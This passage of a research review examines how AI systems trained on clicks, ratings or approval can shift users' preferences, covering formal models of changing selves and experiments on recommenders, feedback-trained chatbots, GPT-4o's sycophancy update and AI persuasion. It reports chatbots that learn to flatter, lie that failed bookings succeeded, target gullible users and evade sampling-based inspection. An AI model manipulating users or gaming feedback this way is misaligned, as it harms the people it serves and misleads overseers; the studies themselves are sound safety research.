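and R_θ(s, a, s′) is how the person would evaluate that step in cognitive state θ. People can also evaluate steps that they would go through in a different state of mind. A sober driver, for example, may have a firm opinion about whether a friend should hand back the car keys later that night, when the driver is drunk and asking for them.

A policy is best according to θ if it maximises

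E[R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …],

where θ stays the same for every step. The setting is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every θ that the person could come to have. The sober driver and the drunk one disagree about the keys, so no policy is best according to both.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the researchers' main example, a system decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. His evaluations are:

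| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he became a believer, while the believer wants always to see it, even if he stopped believing. No policy satisfies both, so the setting is normatively ambiguous.

One way to add up the rewards is to let Bob evaluate each step as he is at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. If he starts in his natural state, the totals are:

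| Horizon | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

No mixture of the two actions does better at any of these horizons. With a horizon of 1 or 2, the best policy is to leave Bob alone. With a horizon of 3 or more, the best policy is to make him a believer immediately and keep him one. The first step of that policy scores 110 points less than doing nothing, but each later step scores 90 more, so two later steps make up for the loss.

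A defender of real-time reward might object that if Bob really hates the idea of spending his life as a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should become more negative as the horizon grows. To protect him, it would have to be below −170 at a horizon of 3 and below −800 at a horizon of 10. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own numbers, natural Bob could respond in turn, and the contest would never end. This reply is persuasive if the numbers come from asking people, who would have a reason to exaggerate, but weaker if they measure something like felt happiness, which people can't raise at will.

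Suppose instead that Bob's initial reward function evaluates every step. If he starts in his natural state, three steps of doing nothing are worth 30 and three steps of showing him conspiracy theories are worth −300, so the system leaves him alone. If he was already a believer when the designers learned his preferences, doing nothing is worth −300 and showing him the content is worth 300, so the system keeps showing it. If he later loses interest by chance, the best policy is to draw him back in, because the evaluation ignores his new preferences.

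The researchers call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again later may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will answer as one. The system treats the same man, with the same possible opinions, in opposite ways depending on when somebody measured his preferences.

### Adding Bob's state of mind to the situation

A fuller description of the situation may seem to be all the model needs. An engineer could include Bob's cognitive state, θ, and write a single reward function, R((s, θ), a), that takes account of whether Bob is a believer.

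Even if the engineer knows which Bob is present, they still have to decide which number to enter for showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them. The believer would say 100, and natural Bob would say −100. Entering 100 means using real-time reward again, and entering −100 means judging by natural Bob's preferences.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary problem with one reward function can express any rule for scoring a whole sequence of steps if its description of the situation includes the full history, but the designer has to choose the rule first.

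Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana gives doing nothing 10 points and a nudge −100. When energetic, she gives doing nothing −100 and a nudge 100, even for times when she is tired. These are the same numbers as Bob's, and the two actions work in the same way. Yet someone who would protect Bob from the content might well want the trainer to nudge Diana. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it will get one of them wrong by that person's standards.

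One can object that the numbers leave out something important. Diana may have installed the trainer herself, for instance, while Bob never asked anyone to make him a believer. The researchers accept that a complete description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information from people as rewards. The designer of a single training app could decide that energetic Diana's judgment counts. But a social-media feed may affect its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics, so its designer would need a rule that works for all of them.

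### The reluctant poet

An AI that serves someone's initial wishes can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he never gets started. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each step at −10.

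Under Derek's initial reward function, the assistant should motivate him and keep doing so. Derek starts out ambitious, but this influence makes him unhappy and he loses the ambition. A hundred steps of this total −1,000 by his own evaluation at the time, and the initial-reward objective doesn't limit how bad it could get.

The example shows why the researchers define an *influence incentive* by its results. An objective has one if every best policy under it changes the course of the person's cognitive states compared with the inaction baseline, whether or not the agent benefits from the change itself. By this definition, even a reward for acting at random creates an influence incentive if random actions change people.

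The cooking game becomes contested in a similar way if the human player cares which job they do. In a thought experiment by Carroll and colleagues, a finished soup is worth 25 points to the player. The player also gets θ points for each onion they put in a pot and 1 − θ for each soup they deliver on a plate. Doing a job makes them like it more, so putting an onion in a pot moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a soup moves it halfway to 0.

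Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who loves only onions can get 3 extra points per soup, and a player who loves only plates can get 1. Under real-time reward, the agent has a reason to block the plates until a plate-lover gives up and learns to enjoy onions. Under initial reward, it has a reason to keep the same player from trying onions, because one onion would move θ from 0 to 0.5. The agent that blocked the onions in the real experiment only had to change what its partner did, but this one gains by controlling what the player likes.

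### How the horizon matters

A longer horizon lets an agent discover influence that takes more steps, and it gives influence more time to increase the agent's reward, as in Bob's case. But it can also reduce the incentive to influence people, because any later loss of reward now counts.

Clickbait is an example of influence whose harm comes later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives an ordinary news story 5 points and a clickbait story 8, but gives every story after the first clickbait story only 2. An agent with a horizon of 1 picks clickbait. With a horizon of 2, clickbait followed by news earns 10 points and news followed by clickbait earns 13, so the agent starts with news. If it makes a new two-step plan after every story, it keeps putting the clickbait off until the next step and never shows it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one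 of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The researchers also constructed a case that combines all three effects. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. With a horizon of 1, the agent can't influence the person. With horizons of 2 to 5 it can, but it would earn fewer points than by doing nothing. Influence is the best policy at horizons from 6 to 15. At 15 it earns 19 points in total, compared with 15 for doing nothing. At 16 it earns only 15, compared with 16 for doing nothing. A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would wrongly conclude that influence is never the best policy in this case. In another of their cases, influence is best at every odd horizon and at no even one.

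Training over a longer horizon can also replace one harm with another. A feed may stop showing clickbait because it drives users away, but learn to make them addicted over the additional steps.

Theorem 1 of the paper describes when a long horizon leads to influence under real-time reward. It assumes that the person has two possible cognitive states, that they cannot return to the first once the agent has moved them to the second, and that nothing happens by chance. If some policy gets more reward per step in the long run after the change than any policy could get without it, then every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough. The agent loses reward only once, while changing the person, and gains at every later step. The theorem doesn't apply to Bob, because he recovers when the system stops. Real people often change back too, and chance affects them, so the theorem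 covers a simplified case. But the same reasoning applies whenever the agent loses little reward at first by influencing someone and the benefits to the agent last.

It can be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A video service may choose each video without planning ahead, but base the choice on how long it predicts the whole viewing session will last. Those predictions depend on what the service tends to recommend later in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning with a long horizon. They add that such accurate predictions are probably hard to get.

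### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

Because no horizon removes the problem, the researchers compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Reason for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | They are the one living through it | Rewards moving them to a state with higher ratings |
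| Final | The person's at the end, for every step | People often judge better in hindsight | Lets the agent shape its own judge |
| Initial | The person's at the start, for every step | Later changes bring the agent no new standard to satisfy | Locks in early views, and can still change the person |
| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had at each step without the agent | Leaves room for natural growth | Gives up on improving that growth, and still changes Derek |
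| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the agent may not alter the course of their cognitive states | Rules out influence directly | Also rules out helpful influence, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | The agent can't gain from later changes | Permits clickbait, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged | One chosen cognitive state's, for every step | One state may be the right judge | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may change the person |
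| ParetoUD | Every reachable cognitive state's, each with a veto | No state ranks the result below inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems on clicks resembles using the real-time objective, while training chatbots on people's ratings can resemble using the final objective, because people rate a reply after reading it.

Under the final objective, the system makes Bob a believer even with a horizon of 1. If it shows him the content, the Bob who evaluates that step is already a believer and gives it 100. If it does nothing, natural Bob gives that step only 10.

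Maximising real-time reward can even override a preference that the person never changes. Suppose someone gives inaction 5 points and influence 0 in their initial state of mind, then 25 and 20 once they have been influenced. They prefer inaction in both states, but three steps of inaction total 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. If the points measure happiness, the agent may be making this person better off. If the person just gives higher ratings in the second state, the agent has ignored their wish without benefiting them. The researchers lean towards respecting the wish.

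In five examples, the researchers also labelled the best policies under each objective as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoided a clearly undesirable policy in all five, mostly by recommending inaction. The researchers acknowledge that readers may disagree with the labels.

### Giving every cognitive state a veto

ParetoUD starts from a test that the researchers call *unambiguous desirability*. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when θ evaluates every step. The policy passes if

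EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

Inaction always passes, since it is never worse than itself. ParetoUD then picks a policy that is *Pareto efficient* among those that pass, meaning no other passing policy is better according to one cognitive state and at least as good according to the rest.

The rule permits influence when every cognitive state agrees that inaction is worse. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade them to do either. With illustrative numbers, the evaluations might be:

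| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while stuck | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The setting is normatively ambiguous because the cook and the teacher disagree about which career is best. But all three prefer either career to staying stuck, so the rule permits both kinds of persuasion without choosing between them. An agent that picked one at random would leave someone's career to chance. Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods for combining people's votes might eventually help divide the gains fairly.

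In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction. Each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, the total according to natural Bob falls by 110, so natural Bob vetoes it. Diana has the same numbers, so the trainer may not nudge her even once. Under this rule, a walking app could not send prompts to someone who would rather not get them when tired, even if they might be glad of them after the walk.

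The veto also extends to every cognitive state the agent could bring about, even those it never would. If a system could turn Bob into someone who hates mathematics, that hypothetical Bob could stop it from teaching him algebra. A system with more power to change people can therefore be allowed to do less. This seems sensible as a precaution, but it would block much ordinary teaching.

But the rule is not always cautious. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, so he rates his day −1. An assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he now drinks two. This scores 0 under his original reward function, but the anxious Charlie, who has still missed his target, rates it −5.

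In the researchers' results, ParetoUD picks this policy. Charlie prefers drinking two units to drinking one in every state of mind, so none of his reward functions rules it out. But the rule never compares being a calm man who aims for two units with being an anxious man who aims for three. Carroll and colleagues say the rule guarantees no harm to any self, but this is true only if harm means a worse result by a fixed standard, not a worse experience.

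### Choosing for a changing self

Philosophers have long debated the same problem in people's decisions about their own lives. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Parfit considered whether people could evaluate their lives as a whole, from no particular point in time. He concluded that this was impossible in practice, because people always make evaluations at a particular moment.

Parfit also discussed two theories of rational choice. According to the self-interest theory, people should do what is best for them in the long run. This gives Derek no clear answer, since becoming a poet changes his opinion of what is best. According to the present-aim theory, people should follow the aims they have now, without giving special weight to later ones. Carroll and colleagues compare this theory to the initial-reward objective, perhaps with the agent replanning at every step from the person's current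 aims. Such an assistant would urge Derek to write until he became a poet, and to stop once he hated it, without weighing his earlier ambition against his later regret.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, recalls a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have pushed him to remain childless, while the values he would have as a parent might have endorsed adopting. His answer was to treat himself as a group of selves with different values. In LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, he says that Parfit's view of persons partly inspired this approach. His 2019 book proposes that such a group should decide by a weighted average:

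value of an option = w₁ · (its value to self 1) + w₂ · (its value to self 2) + …

A weighted average has an advantage over a veto because it can accept a small loss to one self for a large gain to another. Suppose tired Diana gave a nudge −1 and inaction 0, while energetic Diana still gave them 100 and −100. The veto would forbid the nudge, but a weighted average would permit it unless tired Diana had more than 99% of the weight.

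Bob is a harder test. Let w be the weight of natural Bob and 1 − w the weight of the believer. Then one step is worth

show conspiracy theories: −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

do nothing: 10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100.

With equal weights, showing the content scores 0 and doing nothing scores −45, so Bob becomes a believer. Natural Bob needs about 65% of the weight to prevent this. But Diana's original numbers are the same as Bob's, so if tired Diana had that much weight, the trainer couldn't nudge her. To protect Bob and still nudge Diana, a designer has to weight the two cases differently, and would need a reason from outside the numbers, such as how each state of mind came about.

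The required weight also depends on the scale of the numbers. If the believer doubled his numbers without changing his preferences, natural Bob would need about 78% of the weight.

Someone must also decide which selves belong to the group. The believer never exists if the system does nothing, which could be a reason to give him no weight. But the same reasoning would let a person deciding whether to have a child ignore the parent they might become, and Pettigrew's approach is meant to give weight to that future self.

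Carroll and colleagues think that Pettigrew's theory makes significant progress, but raise two further problems. First, if the weights change at every decision, the plans may be inconsistent. For example, Derek's assistant could start him on poetry while his ambition has most of the weight, then abandon the plan once his unhappiness has most of it. Second, natural Bob's −100 may already reflect how much he thinks a future believer's contentment should matter. A separate weight for the believer would then count that consideration twice.

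Weighting doesn't avoid the original choice, since someone still has to decide how much each self counts. A person choosing for themselves can at least take responsibility for the weights, but when a company's agent chooses for millions of users, the agent's designers set the weights for other people.

In 2022, Pettigrew proposed a stricter test for nudges, which requires the person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues regard their veto as extending this test to long sequences of actions. The company's automatic posting abroad, from the earlier example, would pass Pettigrew's test only if the graduates had favoured it before they left.

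### What the model leaves out

Carroll and colleagues assume that people's reward functions are known, and say this strengthens their conclusion because the difficulty remains even then. A designer would still have to learn those functions, though, and how they ask people can affect the answers. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rates than when told its death rates, although the odds were identical.

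*Constructive Alignment* also treats preferences as layered. At any moment, a person may have passing wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person and more abstract values, and these can conflict. The model, by contrast, has only one reward function for each cognitive state. Tired Diana may want to stay on the couch but also want to be someone who exercises. A trainer that took both into account could appeal to what she already cares about, rather than to what a future Diana would want.

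The model can't directly represent how people feel about the way their minds change. Bob might adopt a belief because he read good evidence, or because a feed repeated it until he gave in. Many people would accept the first kind of change and resent the second, even if both led to the same opinions. The researchers suggest extending the model so that people can evaluate the transitions between cognitive states as well as the agent's actions.

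The inaction baseline is another weakness. The natural-shifts, constrained and ParetoUD objectives all depend on it, and the researchers simply assume that the agent has an action that counts as doing nothing. In the clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. This choice can reverse the effect of a veto. If a feed already shows Bob conspiracy theories and its designers treat this as inaction, the believer can veto any attempt to show him fewer.

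All eight objectives add up the value of separate steps. A life that starts badly and ends well can therefore score the same as one that starts well and ends badly. The philosopher James Griffin criticised this "totting-up" of well-being in 1986, and others have argued that the story of a life matters in its own right.

The examples are also very simple, and the researchers chose the numbers in them. A single example can show that an objective may fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Friends, teachers and doctors often help people through changes of heart in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of changing selves. This makes Carroll and colleagues cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could also make acceptable trade-offs, even if no policy is best by every standard. However, an agent trained on real-time reward often gains a lot from making someone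 easier to satisfy, while a friend usually gains little.

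## What do agents learn when people's reactions are the reward?

Nobody can measure directly whether a news feed or a chatbot has done someone good, so companies tend to reward the agents behind them for things they can count, such as clicks or thumbs-up ratings. These proxies come from the person the agent is influencing, so the agent can raise its score either by serving that person better or by changing what they click on and approve of. Bob's case showed why the second approach can be rewarded, but its numbers were invented. Experiments with simulated users, and some with real people, give a better idea of what agents learn in practice.

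### A feed that moves its users' tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommender systems on simulated users whose tastes could change. The simulation represents each user's taste and each item as a direction on a circle, like a compass bearing. The closer an item's direction is to the user's taste, the more the user values it. An item at a right angle to the user's taste has no value to them, and one in the opposite direction has negative value.

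At each step the user sees a selection of items and picks one, with

P(item) ∝ (the item's share of the selection) × exp(β × the item's value to the user).

The number β measures how predictably the user chooses. Suppose half the selection is worth 1 to the user and the other half is worth 0. With β = 1, the user picks one of the better items 73% of the time, and with β = 4, 98% of the time. The researchers made β depend on the user's taste, with peaks of 1 and 4 at two points on the circle. A system rewarded for the value of the chosen items therefore gets more reward from users with some tastes than from others, even if it serves them all equally well.

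The simulated users' tastes also adapt to what they expect to see, as in a 2021 economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues. Someone whose feed is full of football expects more of it and would enjoy the feed more if they liked football, so their taste shifts toward football. They also give weight to their present taste, which limits the change.

A recommender with a long horizon drove nearly all its users into one narrow range of tastes, far from where they started. One with a short horizon did the same to a lesser degree. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, measured against three sets of tastes.

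| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender did best when judged by users' tastes at the time, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the tastes users had started with.

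For the penalised versions, Carroll and colleagues added the second and third columns to the reward, with equal weight. A recommender then loses reward if it leads people to items they would not have liked without its influence. The random feed stands in for the inaction baseline, but users' tastes drifted under it too, towards the opposite part of the circle, so it is not a neutral choice.

The penalised recommenders did better in the last two columns because their reward included those columns, so these gains are less informative than the penalty's drawback. With a long horizon, the penalty removed about 30% of the value users received, as judged by their tastes at the time. A company that depends on engagement might not accept that loss.

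A real company also can't observe its users' tastes directly. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 records of what users had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. The network correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it underestimated the harm the unpenalised one did. It estimated that the unpenalised recommender would score 1.28 when judged by users' starting tastes, but the true score was −0.08.

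The researchers could see that error only because they had simulated the users and knew their true tastes. A simulation can also show that rewarding engagement is enough to make a system shift people's tastes, without anyone asking it to. But it can't show how often this happens, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which shifting tastes would increase the reward. Real users may change more slowly, or for reasons unrelated to what they expect to see next.

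### Chatbots that train on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the updated chatbot held the next round.

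The conversations covered emotional problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. At first, the researchers made all the simulated users reward harmful replies in certain situations. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users' destructive habits and agreeing with their most extreme political views. In the travel conversations, the booking always failed, but the user couldn't see this and tended to give a thumbs-down when told. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

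Most people looking for emotional support would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a habit that harms them, so in these conversations the researchers reduced the share of users who did to 2%. The chatbot then gave sound advice to nearly everyone and harmful encouragement to the 2%.

Such a small minority is enough because the chatbot gets more approval by treating them differently. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice, and 2 approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, but one that can tell the users apart and gives each what they approve of gets 100. The simulated users' descriptions contained clues to who was gullible, such as a tendency to rely too much on the chatbot. The result also held when the researchers didn't tell the chatbot that these users were gullible.

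Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If the chatbot misbehaves with 2% of users, an inspector who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't help much either. In the 2% case, the chatbot's scores were no different from before training.

The researchers also tried two safeguards:

- They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful replies even when such examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the tests, which could give its developers false confidence.
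- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of it worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and relied more on talking users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

When the researchers had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but a developer who believed these explanations would have concluded that the influence was beneficial.

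All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues had instructed them to approve of replies that they shouldn't. They concede that their set-up for the risky decisions was unrealistic, since users who went ahead with them had a good experience and then rated the chatbot highly. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can learn if some users react this way, but not how many do. These results came from horizons of only one or two steps. The researchers also tried up to ten, but training became unstable and the chatbot did not become noticeably more harmful.

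### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Real users' approval played a part in a problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT assistant. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

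The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, quoted in *30th April 2025* (Willison, 2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. The user test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings used in training, and if people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both.

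OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data, and the company has not published an experiment that separates the effects, so the ratings are a plausible cause, but we can't tell how much they contributed. There is also no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people, as the simulated chatbot did. But many people were exposed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and 2% of that would be 10 million.

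### What flattery does to people

A flattering assistant might be harmless if people discounted its praise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether they do in three randomised experiments on conflicts between people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or non-flattering chatbot over eight turns. Participants then rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much flattery changed these ratings on seven-point scales.

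| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but half a point is still a lot for one short conversation. A warmer style made no significant difference. Neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI, so a warning label is unlikely to solve the problem.

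People also trusted the flattering replies more and were more willing to use the same model again. In an earlier version of the work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rated these replies about 9% higher in quality. Training a model on such ratings would train it to flatter.

It is less clear that flattery made people's judgement worse in the live chats. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and no outsider had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. There was also no group without a chatbot, so part of the difference could come from the non-flattering chatbot making people doubt themselves. The imagined conflicts did have an outside verdict, and flattery moved people away from it. All three experiments measured only people's intentions straight afterwards,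 so we don't know how many later apologised.

Evidence on reliance over several weeks is more mixed. In a four-week experiment by OpenAI and MIT, people used chatbots that differed in how engaging they were and whether they spoke or wrote. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot among the measures. According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. But participants decided how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

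*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that avoids this problem by randomly assigning 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive by nature, though a company can still design one to keep people using it. The same paper cites an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as appeals to guilt, and this pressure increased engagement.

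### Rewarding persuasion

A designer can also reward a chatbot for changing people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a model that predicts how far a reply will move someone's opinion. In later conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most. This is a fairly mild use of such a reward, because it selects persuasive replies without changing the chatbot itself.

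With two open models, one small and one large, the selection moved people's opinions by an extra 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The loss of accuracy is small, but nothing in the reward limits it.

Not every attempt to make the chatbots more persuasive had this effect. When the researchers trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 percentage points and persuasiveness hardly changed. Instructing a model to make up facts didn't make it more persuasive either, so falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people better than truths. But the most persuasive chatbots did make more false claims. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0% (about 0.9) were inaccurate. With the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, there were 22.1 claims per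 conversation, of which 29.7% (about 6.6) were inaccurate.

People can't be relied on to notice inaccurate claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between the share of claims that were inaccurate and whether people felt their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). Adding people's approval to the reward would therefore do little to protect accuracy.

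The 2026 study mainly compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its 56 competitive debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and prepared in advance. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The likely reason is speed, since AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

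In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The study instructed these systems to persuade but did not train them to do so. Participants were also paid to talk to them, and people might not otherwise sit through a 14-minute political discussion. But the results suggest how much reward is available to an agent that earns points for agreement or donations. The amount donated would also be the same whether donors were later glad they gave or felt that the chatbot had pressured them.

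Most of the change in opinion faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A reward measured at the end of the conversation would credit the agent with the full change, even though only about a seventh of it lasted.

### Asking again when the outcome is known

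One remedy is to ask people for feedback later, when they have seen what came of the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a conversation as soon as it ends. The two kinds of rating depend on different things:

immediate rating ≈ E[value of the purchase | what the customer believes after the chat]

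later rating ≈ E[value of the purchase | what the customer actually gets].

A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. This won't raise the later rating, because by then the customer has found out.

Waiting for real purchases would slow training, so the researchers simulated them. A language model played the customer, chose a product, learned whether it met the customer's needs and only then rated the chatbot. The simulation may get some facts wrong, but the researchers argue that training still gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead the customer, because nothing it says can change the simulated outcome.

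The researchers scored each purchase from the customer's point of view. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when £400 would have been enough scores 0.8. When the researchers trained chatbots on immediate ratings, the ratings rose but this score fell below zero, whereas both rose when they used later ratings.

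They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot right after the conversation, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
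| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

At first, people liked the two chatbots about equally. It became clear which one had helped them only after the outcome, so the case for later feedback is strong for this kind of advice. But the goal was unusually clear. The researchers gave each participant a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, that was quick to check in the product's description.

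Outside such a setting, people may never see the outcome that matters. Participants who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so they couldn't know whether the chatbot had put them off a good product. The booking chatbot that talked users out of their trips would go unpenalized for the same reason. To prevent this, a designer would have to show people what they had missed as well as what they got.

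It is also unclear how long to wait before asking for someone's reaction. Someone who takes up smoking on a chatbot's advice might be pleased with the advice after a week but regret following it twenty years later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

Waiting longer for a rating also gives the influence more time to change the rater, as in Bob's case. Someone who took a chatbot's flattering advice and never apologised may lose a friend and still feel sure, looking back, that the friend was to blame.

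## Can influence be judged without first settling what is good?

People's later opinion of an influence is a poor guide if the influence has shaped that opinion. Another approach is to judge how an agent influences people rather than the outcomes it produces. Two people who disagree about whether a friend should eat more salad may still agree that nobody should lie to her about it. If people agreed on enough rules like this, a designer could rule out bad influence without first deciding which outcomes are good.

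A good test of this idea is the case of Alice, who asked her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later told it to order some. In a variation Carroll and colleagues describe, a company trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that calming her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore ignored her original wish and supported her unhealthy eating. She ended up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might have been horrified.

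The story raises two questions. The first is whether the assistant may soothe Alice until she stops caring about her diet, and the second is whether it should place the order if she changed her mind on her own. Rules about acceptable means are designed for the first question and may not help much with the second.

### Reasons and evidence

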